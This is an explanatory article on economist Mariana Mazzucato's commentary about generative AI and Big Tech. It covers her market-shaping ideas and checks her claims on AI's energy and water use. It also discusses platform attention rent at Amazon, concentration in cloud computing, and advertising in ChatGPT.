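# Mariana Mazzucato's public commentary on generative AI and Big Tech

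## Who Mazzucato is and what she has written about AI

Mariana Mazzucato is an economist of innovation at University College London (UCL) and an adviser to governments on several continents. Her books argue that states contribute far more to innovation than most economists acknowledge. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, she has also written for a general audience about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Her three main claims are that AI uses energy and water in amounts its makers do not disclose, that AI companies may come to make their money from other people's work, as search and shopping platforms did, and that governments should shape the AI market early instead of repairing it later. She wrote many of these pieces with co-authors.

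Mazzucato studied history at Tufts University and received her doctorate in economics from the New School for Social Research in New York in 1999. Her early papers, listed in Mazzucato's curriculum vitae (2025), were about how industries change over time, with car makers and personal computers as cases. She held posts at the Open University and the University of Sussex before moving in 2017 to UCL, where she founded and still directs the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. Two of her co-authors on AI, Ilan Strauss and Fausto Gernone, come from the institute.

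Her government work includes seven years on Scotland's Council of Economic Advisers, a post as special economic adviser to the Italian prime minister Giuseppe Conte in 2020, and a seat since 2019 on the South African president's advisory council. Some of her other posts are more relevant to AI. She co-chaired the Global Commission on the Economics of Water from 2022 to 2024, which probably explains why she writes about AI's use of water as well as electricity. She sat on the board of the Italian electricity company Enel from 2020 to 2023, and has belonged to a UNESCO expert group on AI governance since 2024. She is not a computer scientist, and her articles are much more about who owns AI and who pays for it than about how the models work.

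Dugmore (2026) reported in *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, a New Statesman profile, that Joe Biden's administration consulted Mazzucato on the CHIPS Act, its semiconductor programme, and that Keir Starmer drew on her work for the "missions" in Labour's 2024 manifesto.

### The ideas her AI commentary takes for granted

The oldest of these ideas is the state as an investor. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mazzucato argued that governments do more than fix problems that private firms leave behind. They also take early risks on new technology, when success is far from certain. Her usual examples come from American defence and intelligence spending. In *Resisting digital feudalism*, a 2025 article that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished, she asked what Google would be without an internet funded by the defence research agency DARPA, or Uber without satellite positioning funded by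 the US Navy. She concludes that taxpayers who carry the risk should, in fairness, share in the reward. In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (2026), she made the same complaint about clean energy, which the US government funded under contracts that gave it nothing back.

Historically, public money often came first, but that isn't enough to determine how much of a finished product's value it accounts for, since the companies also spent heavily on turning research into something people would buy.

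*The Value of Everything* (2018) examines who creates value in an economy, by producing something useful, and who extracts it, by taking a share of what others have produced. Extraction usually takes the form of economic rent, which is income above what is needed to supply a good or service, earned by controlling something scarce. Suppose a man owns the only car park beside a football ground and would willingly keep it open for £5 a car, but drivers pay him £30 on match days. The extra £25 is rent, because it buys drivers no more space or better service and he gets it only because nobody else has land there.

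In *Preventing digital feudalism*, republished by Social Europe, Mazzucato compared the owners of search and shopping platforms to 17th-century landowners and the oil barons. She did not count all their income as rent, because she accepted that some of the ways an algorithm divides value among customers, suppliers and the platform may reflect real competition. Calling a particular stream of income rent therefore requires evidence about that stream, which outsiders have trouble getting while the company keeps its algorithm secret.

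Mazzucato's *Mission Economy* (2021) is about missions, which are bold public goals with deadlines. The government sets the goal and invests alongside whichever firms will work towards it, which she calls picking the willing instead of picking winners. Her model is the moon landing. Labour's version disappointed her because it made economic growth one of the missions. She sees growth as a result of successful missions, and thinks a government that aims at growth itself has not yet decided what should grow or for whom.

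The most important distinction in her writing on AI is between market fixing and market shaping. Market fixing is the textbook role of the state, in which markets mostly work and the government steps in to correct failures, such as a factory polluting a river. Market shaping means that the state sets a market's direction and terms from the start, through what it funds, what it buys and the conditions it attaches. The reasoning is that every market already has a direction, because somebody chose the technical design and the business model, and those choices determine who can do what with a technology long before regulators get involved.

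Mazzucato and Gernone (2024), in *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, illustrated the difference with two networks. Early public work on the internet, some of it at DARPA, settled on a neutral design that treats everyone's data alike, so anyone who got online could build on it. In American telephony, the state mostly regulated and left innovation to private monopolies, and in 1955 AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers. The contrast is a fair illustration but weak proof, because it compares one success with one failure. The telephone example can also be used against their argument, since a public body imposed the ban at the request of the company it was supposed to regulate.

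Mazzucato's critics on the right make a similar argument about her whole programme. Public-choice theorists, who study officials as people with interests of their own, suspect that "mission-oriented policy" will in practice mean subsidies for well-connected firms, as Dugmore reported. Mazzucato shares some of this worry. In *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025), which Arab News reprinted, she and the economist Tommaso Valletti objected to the British government's choice of Microsoft UK's chief executive to chair its advisory council on industrial strategy. Her critics' remedy is to give the state less to hand out, while she wants it to drive a harder bargain.

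A more awkward objection is that many governments have adopted her vocabulary without obviously delivering her results. Mazzucato answers that they misapply her ideas. In *The Common Good Economy*, a June 2026 essay launching the book of that name, she called this "mission-washing", meaning old policies under a new label. Her answer has some merit, but a theory is hard to test if all its failures count as misuse. In the same essay, she conceded that the methods in her books on the entrepreneurial state and on missions could serve the military-industrial complex as easily as public health. Donald Trump's administration has taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Mazzucato told Dugmore that Trump was borrowing parts of her 2013 book and ignoring the part about sharing rewards with citizens. Her new book is meant to explain how a society should choose its goals and divide the gains,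 which her method had not covered.

### The articles in order

Mazzucato published most of her AI pieces through Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers around the world, so the same text appears in several places, sometimes under slightly different dates.

- 2 October 2019. Mazzucato (2019), in *Preventing Digital Feudalism*, argued that digital platforms collect rents by means of technologies that taxpayers paid for. AI comes up only briefly, but the later articles reuse much of the argument.
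- 28 July 2022. Mazzucato, Schaake and colleagues (2022), in *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, a working paper, applied market shaping to AI four months before ChatGPT. They traced American public investment in the field back to the 1950s.
- 27 December 2022. The Jordan Times printed an article by Ramos and Mazzucato, written within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Gabriela Ramos was then an assistant director-general of UNESCO, and the two called for an end to light-touch self-regulation.
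- 28 February 2024. Mazzucato and Strauss (2024) wrote *The Algorithm and Its Discontents*, which Project Syndicate's page on Strauss summarises as five principles for putting the public good ahead of short-term profit.
- 12 April 2024. *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, with Gernone, welcomed the European Union's AI Act and argued that regulation alone would not be enough. Project Syndicate's page on Gernone also lists the article under 11 March.
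- 30 May 2024. The Guardian published *The ugly truth behind ChatGPT*, her article on the electricity and water that AI consumes.
- 7 February 2025. In *Resisting Digital Feudalism*, written for the AI Action Summit in Paris, Mazzucato returned to her 2019 theme and applied it to AI developers. Project Syndicate's page on Mazzucato gives the date.
- 11 February 2025. *Governing AI for the Public Interest*, with Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, criticised the British government's AI plan for offering technology companies money and contracts without conditions.
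- 4 June 2026. Allen Lane published *The Common Good Economy* in Britain, and the American edition followed in September. Mariana Mazzucato's website lists a run of interviews that month, among them one with the American news programme Democracy Now! on 15 September and one with the German magazine Surplus on 26 September.

Mazzucato seems to have published no articles devoted to AI after February 2025. Social Europe's list of her pieces runs into 2026, and the closest to the subject is a response to Mario Draghi's plan for the European economy, in which she called for "digital sovereignty". Her launch essay for the new book discusses vaccines, semiconductor subsidies and the data held by the city of Barcelona, but does not mention AI. Her case about AI therefore rests mainly on texts from late 2022 to early 2025, when the technology looked quite different from how it looks at the end of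 2026.

### Which harms she has in mind

*AI in the Common Interest*, which Mazzucato wrote with Ramos, covered the widest range of topics. It opened with the technology news of 2022, from Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to ChatGPT, and listed the good AI could do in farming, energy and medical diagnosis before turning to bias. Ramos and Mazzucato cited an experiment in which robots running on a machine-learning algorithm behaved in racist and sexist ways, and warned that software for managing welfare benefits might discriminate against families in real need. They also pointed to governments that use facial recognition to watch political dissenters.

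The harm Mazzucato raises most often is concentration of power. Ramos and Mazzucato wrote that a few powerful players dominate AI, citing the fact that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. But that figure is about countries, and two countries can have many competing firms. Mazzucato and Valletti later gave a more relevant figure, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67% of the market for cloud computing, the rented computing power that most AI developers need.

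From 2024, Mazzucato's commentary focuses more on money. She and Gernone objected that AI companies train their models on copyrighted text, audio and images without restraint, and predicted that less income would reach the artists whose work the models depend on. They expected AI to reward capital and reduce the returns to labour. A Guardian article is devoted to AI's resource use. *Resisting Digital Feudalism* has a paragraph on the same subject, and also lists things that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose, including where their training data comes from and what guardrails they place on their models. The article with Valletti briefly mentions deepfakes and disinformation. The articles with Gernone and Valletti do not discuss racial and gender bias, which was prominent in Mazzucato's early commentary.

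These texts hardly discuss loss of control, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people cannot stop it. When Mazzucato asks who is in charge of AI, she considers only companies and governments. In 2019 she wrote that the threat from AI lies in how people design and deploy it, not in the pace of its development. Her view differs from that of researchers who worry most about pace because they doubt that anyone will learn to control such systems in time.

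The exception is a remark in the article with Ramos. The two wrote that the state came to the rescue late and at great cost after the 2008 financial crisis and again in the pandemic, and that with AI nobody knows whether a late rescue would work at all. They cited a report in The Economist that developers are often surprised by the power of their own creations. People who fear losing control of AI start from much the same premise, but Ramos and Mazzucato used it only as one more reason to act early, then turned to public funding and the skills of the civil service. The premise also complicates their own proposal, because if developers cannot foresee what their systems will do, a government trying to set the technology's direction in advance will have difficulty foreseeing it too.

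## The energy and water cost of AI

Mazzucato criticised AI's energy and water use mainly in her 2024 Guardian article, *The ugly truth behind ChatGPT and other programs*. She argued that the word "cloud" makes people forget the data centres behind it, which consume a great deal of electricity. She described large language models as some of the most energy-intensive technologies, and complained that the companies making them had kept quiet about how much energy they use, probably to avoid worrying anyone.

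She also argued that companies looking for cheap electricity may build in the southern United States and worsen water shortages in its drier parts. Mining lithium and cobalt for data centre batteries uses water, can pollute it, and often involves poor treatment of workers. Data centres also compete with homes for electricity. She gave the example of Bicester, a town in Oxfordshire, where plans for 7,000 new homes stopped because the local network had no capacity for them. She proposed that governments support technology companies only if the companies disclose their environmental practices and impacts.

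The article's numbers are weaker than its argument. Only one of its three headline figures, for the water used to train a language model, is about AI. The other two compare the cloud with commercial flights and a pop video with home heating, and both are wrong by a wide margin.

### Water for training GPT-3

Mazzucato wrote that cooling the machines that trained "ChatGPT-3" at Microsoft's data centres could have used about 700,000 litres of water. She meant GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose successors power ChatGPT. The number comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the group of Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside.

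Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Power stations and hydroelectric reservoirs also lose water to evaporation, so a data centre uses water indirectly whenever it draws electricity. Li and colleagues estimated both amounts for training GPT-3, which took an estimated 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Microsoft's American data centres evaporated an average of 0.55 litres per kWh, which gives about 708,000 litres on site. For the water used off site, they added 17% to the electricity for cooling and other overheads, then multiplied by 3.14 litres, the American average for generating a kWh. That gives another 4.7 million litres.

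Mazzucato therefore quoted the smaller part of a total of 5.4 million litres. She was also right to write "could have", because OpenAI has not said where it trained the model. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for many of Microsoft's locations, and the results varied widely.

| Location | On site (million litres) | Off site (million litres) | Total (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.03 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
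| Texas | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| US average | 0.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Arizona | 2.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Washington state | 1.2 | 14.1 | 15.3 |

None of these totals is large for a big company. Google's own data centres evaporated more than 23 billion litres for cooling in 2023, or 700,000 litres about every 16 minutes, according to company figures that Li and colleagues cite. The growth rate is probably more worrying, since Google's figure rose by about 17% that year.

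The same paper forecasts that AI will account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water withdrawal in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. Withdrawal includes all water taken from rivers and other sources, and about nine-tenths of it would go back. Li and colleagues expected AI to evaporate 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres. Later writers have blurred the difference. For example, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, compares the withdrawal figure with the yearly "consumption" of Denmark and the United Kingdom.

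### Flights and "Despacito"

The claim that the cloud emits more than commercial flights probably comes from *The Staggering Ecological Impacts of Computation and the Cloud*, where Gonzalez Monserrate, an anthropologist who spent years doing fieldwork in data centres, made the comparison in similar words. But in the same paragraph he put data centres at 0.3% of global carbon emissions, or 2% with laptops, phones and other networked devices included. Aviation's share was higher than either figure, at about 2.5% in 2023, according to Climate Action Tracker's *International Aviation*.

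Flights emit about five times as much carbon dioxide as the electricity used by data centres. *Energy and AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts emissions from data centres' electricity at 180 million tonnes. *Facts & figures*, by the aviation industry group ATAG, puts emissions from flights at 942 million tonnes in 2024. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, has an obvious interest in such comparisons but makes a sound objection to them. They include emissions from manufacturing devices for computing but only emissions in use for aircraft, and they ignore the extra warming that aircraft cause at altitude.

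Mazzucato also wrote that 5 billion YouTube plays of the song "Despacito" used as much energy as heating 40,000 American homes for a year. Elegant (2019), in the Fortune article *The Internet Cloud Has a Dirty Secret*, had made nearly the same comparison, but with the homes' total energy use instead of heating alone. Elegant also reported that 6.4 million American homes used 70 billion kWh of electricity in 2014, or about 10,900 kWh each. At that rate, 40,000 homes use about 440 million kWh a year, or 0.088 kWh for each of the 5 billion plays. The video lasts a little over four and a half minutes, so the claim implies about 1.1 kWh per hour of viewing.

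*The carbon footprint of streaming video* (IEA, 2020) estimated that an hour of streaming in 2019 used about 0.077 kWh, roughly a fifteenth as much. At that rate, 5 billion views would use as much electricity as about 2,700 homes do in a year. Most of that would power the viewers' screens. The IEA attributed only 5% of streaming's electricity to data centres, which Mazzucato was writing about, so their share would equal the yearly use of about 140 homes.

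The IEA worked from Netflix data, and equipment was less efficient when "Despacito" came out in 2017, so the true number may be somewhat higher, but it is very unlikely to be 15 times higher. The IEA examined a related "Despacito" claim of 1.66 kWh an hour and pointed out that, at that rate, YouTube alone would use more electricity than all the world's data centres and data networks combined.

### What a prompt uses

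Some of the best measurements of everyday AI use come from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for which Google metered the machines that run its Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a television uses in nine seconds, and evaporated 0.26 millilitres of water, or five drops. AI chips used 58% of the electricity. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling and other overheads.

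Other estimates from 2025 are close to this. Elsworth and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT prompt, and a figure of 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not explain how he got it. A widely quoted 2023 estimate was ten times as high, at around 3 watt-hours.

Google's figure of five drops per prompt leaves out the water that power stations evaporate. At the American average that Li and colleagues used, 0.24 watt-hours would add about 0.75 millilitres and bring the total to about 1 millilitre. Elsworth and colleagues nevertheless compared the five drops with an earlier estimate of 50 millilitres by Li and colleagues, most of which was power-station water. For cooling alone, Li and colleagues had estimated 2.2 millilitres for a request to GPT-3. Google's figure is about an eighth of that cooling estimate, but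 about a two-hundredth of the 50 millilitres.

Ren and David Patterson, one of the Google researchers who later wrote the company's estimate, had already disagreed about these numbers. In Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, Ren said that his group's figure for water per query was about four times too low. Patterson did not see the science behind the outside estimates and thought an accurate one would require close cooperation with a company like Google.

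Google's figures are also a poor guide to its total use. They are medians, so they don't reflect the few very demanding prompts that consume a disproportionate share of the energy. The study leaves out training. Its carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, is reduced to account for the clean energy Google buys. Without that adjustment, the emissions from electricity would be more than three times as high.

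Mazzucato gave a figure only for the water used in training AI, but a popular model soon uses more in answering queries. Li and colleagues assumed that a request to GPT-3 took 4 watt-hours, so training the model used as much energy as about 320 million requests. Science News reported that ChatGPT handled 13 million queries a day. At that rate, a model like GPT-3 would take less than a month to use more energy answering queries than it had used in training. The comparison is much harder to make for current models because developers rarely publish energy figures for training or use.

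A short text prompt is also a poor guide to how people use AI now. The IEA reported in its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. It calculated that if simple AI queries replaced all conventional web searches, they would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. But making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If a simple reply uses the 0.24 Wh that Google measured, a task that takes 1,000 times as much energy would use 0.24 kWh, enough for about three hours of streamed video by the IEA's estimate.

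### Total electricity use

Demand has grown faster than efficiency. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and 485 TWh in 2025. In its update, the IEA estimated that electricity use grew 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% in those that specialise in AI, and projected 950 TWh for 2030. By November 2026, the IEA's projection under governments' stated policies had reached roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

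An earlier IEA forecast looks less accurate. In *Resisting Digital Feudalism*, which Gulf News carried in 2025 as *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, Mazzucato quoted the IEA's warning that electricity use by data centres, AI and cryptocurrency "could double by 2026" from its 2022 level. The IEA has since estimated that data centres' use grew by about 12% a year from 2017 to 2024, which implies around 330 TWh in 2022. If their use rises by another 17% in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh, or 1.7 times the 2022 level. For the combined total to double, cryptocurrency's use would have to have grown much faster than data centres'. The IEA said only that use "could" double, but the forecast will probably turn out somewhat too high.

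In the same article, Mazzucato hoped that cheaper models like those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would reduce AI's environmental impact. Efficiency has improved greatly since then, but total use has risen.

The climate effect remains modest compared with that of other industries. In 2025 the IEA wrote that fears of AI accelerating climate change "appear overstated", and expected data centres to produce less than 1.5% of the energy sector's emissions until 2035. It also counted them among the fastest-growing sources of emissions. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reported the IEA's latest projection, under which data centres would still emit far less than aircraft do today.

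### Water, minerals and homes

Mazzucato's argument is much stronger on local effects. According to the IEA, nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, so data centres can use a large share of a region's electricity even though they use a small share of the world's.

*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on AI's water use, reports that the American West and Southwest have roughly 20% of the country's servers but about 70% of the industry's water-scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water used in dry places. In Mesa, Arizona, where Gonzalez Monserrate spent six months, some politicians opposed new data centres because of the water they would use. Water use varies more across the South than Mazzucato suggested. Li and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 in Texas would have taken about a quarter as much water as in Arizona.

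Companies can avoid evaporating water on site by using air cooling, which Google has promised to do in new data centres in areas of high water stress. But air cooling usually takes more electricity, so power stations may use more water and offset some of the saving.

The article gives no quantities for lithium or cobalt, so it is hard to judge how much of the damage from mining is due to AI. Data centres' demand for batteries is growing. AI computers can change their power draw by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and operators increasingly use lithium-ion batteries to smooth these swings. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. Cobalt is a weaker example, because some lithium-ion batteries contain none. Mazzucato might have added gallium, a metal used in advanced chips and power electronics, since the IEA estimated that data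 centres could need more than a tenth of today's supply by 2030.

Bicester is also an awkward example, because Mazzucato blamed Britain's outdated network for the pause in building and did not say that a data centre had taken the capacity. *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?* (Gilbert, 2025), written for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, gives a better one. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders that they might get no grid connections in Hillingdon, Ealing or Hounslow for 13 years, because new data centres along the M4 motorway had claimed so much electricity. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so generative AI can hardly have been the main cause, but it adds to the same kind of demand.

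Competition for grid connections has since become fiercer. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the British engineering institution IET, reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will not build all of them, but Kapoor (2026) argued in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* that when capacity is scarce, somebody has to decide whether a housing estate, a factory or a data centre gets it first. He thinks developers should help pay for expanding the grid. Data centres could raise or lower household bills. The IEA points out that where a region has electricity to spare, a large and steady customer can lower prices by spreading the fixed costs of the network.

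### Who should disclose what

Gilbert mainly objected to articles that make people feel guilty for using chatbots. Using the old estimate of nearly 3 watt-hours per message, he calculated that roasting one tray of potatoes takes as much electricity as 1,379 ChatGPT messages. Epoch AI's newer estimate would raise that number to more than 13,000. He also objected that writers confuse generative AI with data centres in general, when AI of all kinds accounted for only 14% of data centres' energy use.

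The second objection applies to Mazzucato's article, which refers to flights and a pop video. The first mostly does not, because she criticised companies and governments and never asked anyone to stop using ChatGPT. She and Gilbert largely agree on what to do. Gilbert was worried about the energy that rival developers use to train nearly identical models, and about the effect of data centres on the places around them. He wrote that only the big technology companies know the real numbers, and that governments may have to force them to report their electricity use, water use and energy sources.

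Mazzucato's charge that companies kept quiet was mostly fair in 2024, at least for individual models. Google and Meta already published yearly totals for their data centres, and Li and colleagues could make their estimate only because Microsoft published efficiency figures for each location. Google has since published figures for prompts, but a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to count. Some operators may not have the numbers. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites a finding that fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure how efficiently they use water.

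The EU has made some reporting compulsory. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year to a European database. The public can see combined figures but not those of individual sites. Because the reports cover whole data centres, they do not show how much energy or water was used to train a particular model. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to regulators on request. The Act does not require them to publish the figure or to document water use.

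British rules are older and more general. Since 2019, large companies have had to report their yearly UK energy use and emissions, but only for the company as a whole. The rules do not require them to report water use or give separate figures for data centres or AI models.

Mazzucato's proposal would reach fewer companies than a law, because a developer that wanted no government support could disclose nothing. But a government could demand more in return for its support than either set of rules requires, such as published figures for the energy and water used in each training run.

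## The warning that AI will repeat the history of the platforms

Mazzucato's warning about how AI companies will make money is older than ChatGPT. She called the 2019 version digital feudalism, in which a few platforms control access to customers and information and charge everyone who needs it. In the article that Social Europe republished, she granted that Amazon and Google had started out as a good deal for most people. Amazon sold books from small publishers that local shops would not have stocked, including her own first book. She objected that both companies later favoured their own brands and left firms that did not advertise at a severe disadvantage.

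Mazzucato expected the owner of a network to be large, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, and she saw no reason why many small Googles would behave better than one. Since she did not think the problem was simply the companies' size, she needed another way to tell a fair charge from an unfair one.

### How a platform earns attention rent

In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) started from the fact that Amazon offers far more products than anyone can compare, so shoppers rely on the order in which the site lists them. While that order follows relevance, price and reviews, shoppers learn to trust the top results, and sellers join because the shoppers are there. Once both groups depend on the site, Amazon can put paid listings at the top. Shoppers keep clicking on whatever comes first, and a seller who had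 earned a high place has to pay to get it back. The money Amazon makes this way is algorithmic attention rent.

Strauss and colleagues disputed the usual antitrust argument that a platform with poor results will lose its users because competition is only a click away. They answered that this assumes shoppers can tell when the results are poor, even though they rely on the platform to do the comparing for them. In *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss (2024) suggested using the "organic" ranking, which the platform's own algorithm produces before anyone pays, as a benchmark. The further the page departs from that ranking, the more the platform is probably taking. The benchmark is imperfect because Amazon also designs the organic ranking, but researchers can measure it.

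*Behind the clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2024) examined the three most-clicked products in each of more than 2,000 Amazon searches and estimated how far price, quality and place on the screen explained the clicks. Ads typically filled four of the five most prominent places. The most-clicked ads were on average 17% more expensive and a third less relevant than the most-clicked organic results. Shoppers also paid less attention to price and relevance in those five places than elsewhere on the page.

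### A seller who buys back her place

Suppose a seller's desk lamp is the first result on Amazon. It sells for $20. Making and delivering it costs $12, and Amazon takes a 15% commission of $3, so she makes $5 on each sale. A hundred shoppers click on the lamp each day, and ten of them buy it. Amazon then places four ads above it, and its clicks fall to 40 a day.

She can bid for the top ad. The highest bidder gets the first position and pays the next-highest bid for each click (Yu 2024, *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*). If the next-highest bid is 30 cents and the ad brings back her 60 lost clicks, she pays $18 a day.

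| Per day | Before the ads | Pushed down the page | After buying the top ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Lamps sold | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Profit before advertising | $50 | $20 | $50 |
| Payment for clicks | $0 | $0 | $18 |
| Profit left | $50 | $20 | $32 |

Buying the ad makes sense because it leaves her with $32 instead of $20. But she sells no more lamps than she did at the start, and $18 goes to Amazon. To recover it, she would have to raise her price by about $2.10, assuming she lost no customers. A click is worth up to 50 cents to her, so if a rival with similar costs bids that much, the ad leaves her no extra profit.

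The example leaves out the sellers whom ads help. A new lamp with no reviews may be excellent and still rank fortieth, and an ad can get it noticed. Yu, then an economist at Stanford University, tried to weigh the two effects with data on over a million searches from 2022. He found a price gap close to the team's, with products in top ads 16% more expensive than comparable organic results. In his model, replacing every ad with an organic result would raise the benefit to shoppers by 12.6% and sellers' profits by 14.1%, if Amazon kept its commission the same.

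Without ads, Amazon would probably raise its commission. Yu calculated that the increase would be 4.7 percentage points, which would leave shoppers 4.3% and sellers 8.4% worse off than they are with the ads. This seriously weakens the case for treating advertising income as pure rent, because the ads partly replace a fee that Amazon would otherwise charge openly. Yu's results support a more modest version of the team's case. He found that some ads are better than none, but that Amazon shows more than is best for either shoppers or sellers.

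### The argument about AI

Mazzucato and Gernone applied this history to AI in April 2024. On Project Syndicate they wrote that Google and Amazon had each become one big "payola" scheme, a word for the secret payments that record companies made to get songs on the radio, and that AI systems could go the same way. Mazzucato's two articles of February 2025 added most of the reasons. Her argument rests on four premises:

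- Platforms got worse once they were dominant.
- AI developers depend on a cloud market that a few of the same companies control.
- Developers hide their training data, their safeguards and how they make money from users.
- Governments waited for the platforms to do harm before acting, and by then it was too late.

The Amazon research supports the claim about platforms fairly well, although "payola" is too strong, since Amazon labels its ads. Both studies compare ads with organic results rather than tracking the quality of results over time. But Amazon's advertising revenue grew from under $3 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023, so the advertising Yu's team measured mostly developed while Amazon was dominant. The articles give no comparable measurements for Google.

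The timing of the US case against Amazon supports Mazzucato's argument about waiting. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company in 2023, partly over its ads, when its advertising business was already more than 15 times as large as in 2016. But early action could have failed too. If Yu is right, banning Amazon's ads in 2016 might have left shoppers worse off.

### The cloud and DeepSeek

Mazzucato and Valletti, in the article Arab News carried, called cloud computing power the main bottleneck in AI. The 67% share they gave for Amazon, Google and Microsoft has hardly changed. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) gives the three companies about 65% of the global public cloud market in July 2026, and the two-point difference could easily come from how analysts define the market. Britain's market is at least as concentrated. According to Balanced Economy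 Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*, the British competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of cloud spending.

Chips may be a tighter bottleneck than the cloud. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*, a study of 12 generative AI start-ups, found that 11 of them used Nvidia's chips, and put Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 80 to 95%.

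Concentration also gives the cloud companies less control over the biggest AI developers than one might expect from the 67% figure. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote in 2025 that deals between cloud companies and AI developers had moved from exclusivity to mutual dependence. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) points out that Anthropic relies heavily on all three cloud companies. But a customer of three suppliers can at least play them off against each other, while a small start-up has much less room to bargain.

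The argument also has a gap, because a cloud company could collect rent on computers by overcharging AI developers without anyone collecting attention rent, which comes from steering users. The two rents are connected, since a developer with large cloud bills needs more money from its users, and Google is in a position to collect both. World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire* describes big technology companies as active at every level of AI, from hardware and cloud computing to training data, models and applications.

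Mazzucato asked whether more efficient AI methods could break the cloud companies' hold in an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, weeks after a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American technology shares. She hoped DeepSeek might loosen that hold but said it was too early to tell. So far, more efficient methods have not broken it. The Nation Thailand's *The Big Three Dominate Global Cloud Market* (2025) reported that spending on cloud infrastructure grew 25% in the second quarter of 2025, after DeepSeek's release, and that the market was heading for more than $400 billion that year.

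The likely reason is that people used more AI as it became cheaper, as happened with electricity. The cloud companies could also offer DeepSeek's model to their customers, since anyone may download it, and Microsoft and Amazon were doing so within days of the fall in share prices. Efficient open models threaten companies that sell access to a model, but companies that rent out computers can charge for running these models too.

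### What developers hide

According to Mazzucato, OpenAI and Anthropic conceal their training data and guardrails, as well as how they enforce their terms of service, how much harm their products do through addictive or underage use, and how far they make money from users' attention.

Mazzucato was right about training data. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of what they trained a new model on, but a novelist can't learn from a summary whether her book was included. She overstated the case on guardrails, because Anthropic had published the "constitution" it trains its models to follow in 2023, and OpenAI had published a specification of how its models should behave in 2024. Those documents describe what the companies intend, and outsiders still struggle to check how well the guardrails work.

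The complaint about attention matters more now than when she made it, because OpenAI has started to sell advertising.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026, saying they would help make AI "accessible to everyone", as Fortune (2026) reported. The ads began in the United States on 9 February, a year after Mazzucato's article. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, would see ads matched to the topic of their conversation, their past chats and the ads they had responded to. Ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

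The ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reported that it had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, and that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the ads were earning money at a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Amazon's ads earned about $3 billion in 2016.

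Mazzucato was right that advertising would come to AI. One of her more specific predictions, that AI companies might charge users to avoid ads, has also come true. ChatGPT users can avoid ads by moving to a more expensive plan, or by staying on the free plan and accepting fewer messages a day.

She also predicted that information would get worse, but there is no good evidence of that yet. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one language model reads the conversation and proposes possible ads, while a separate system writes the reply.

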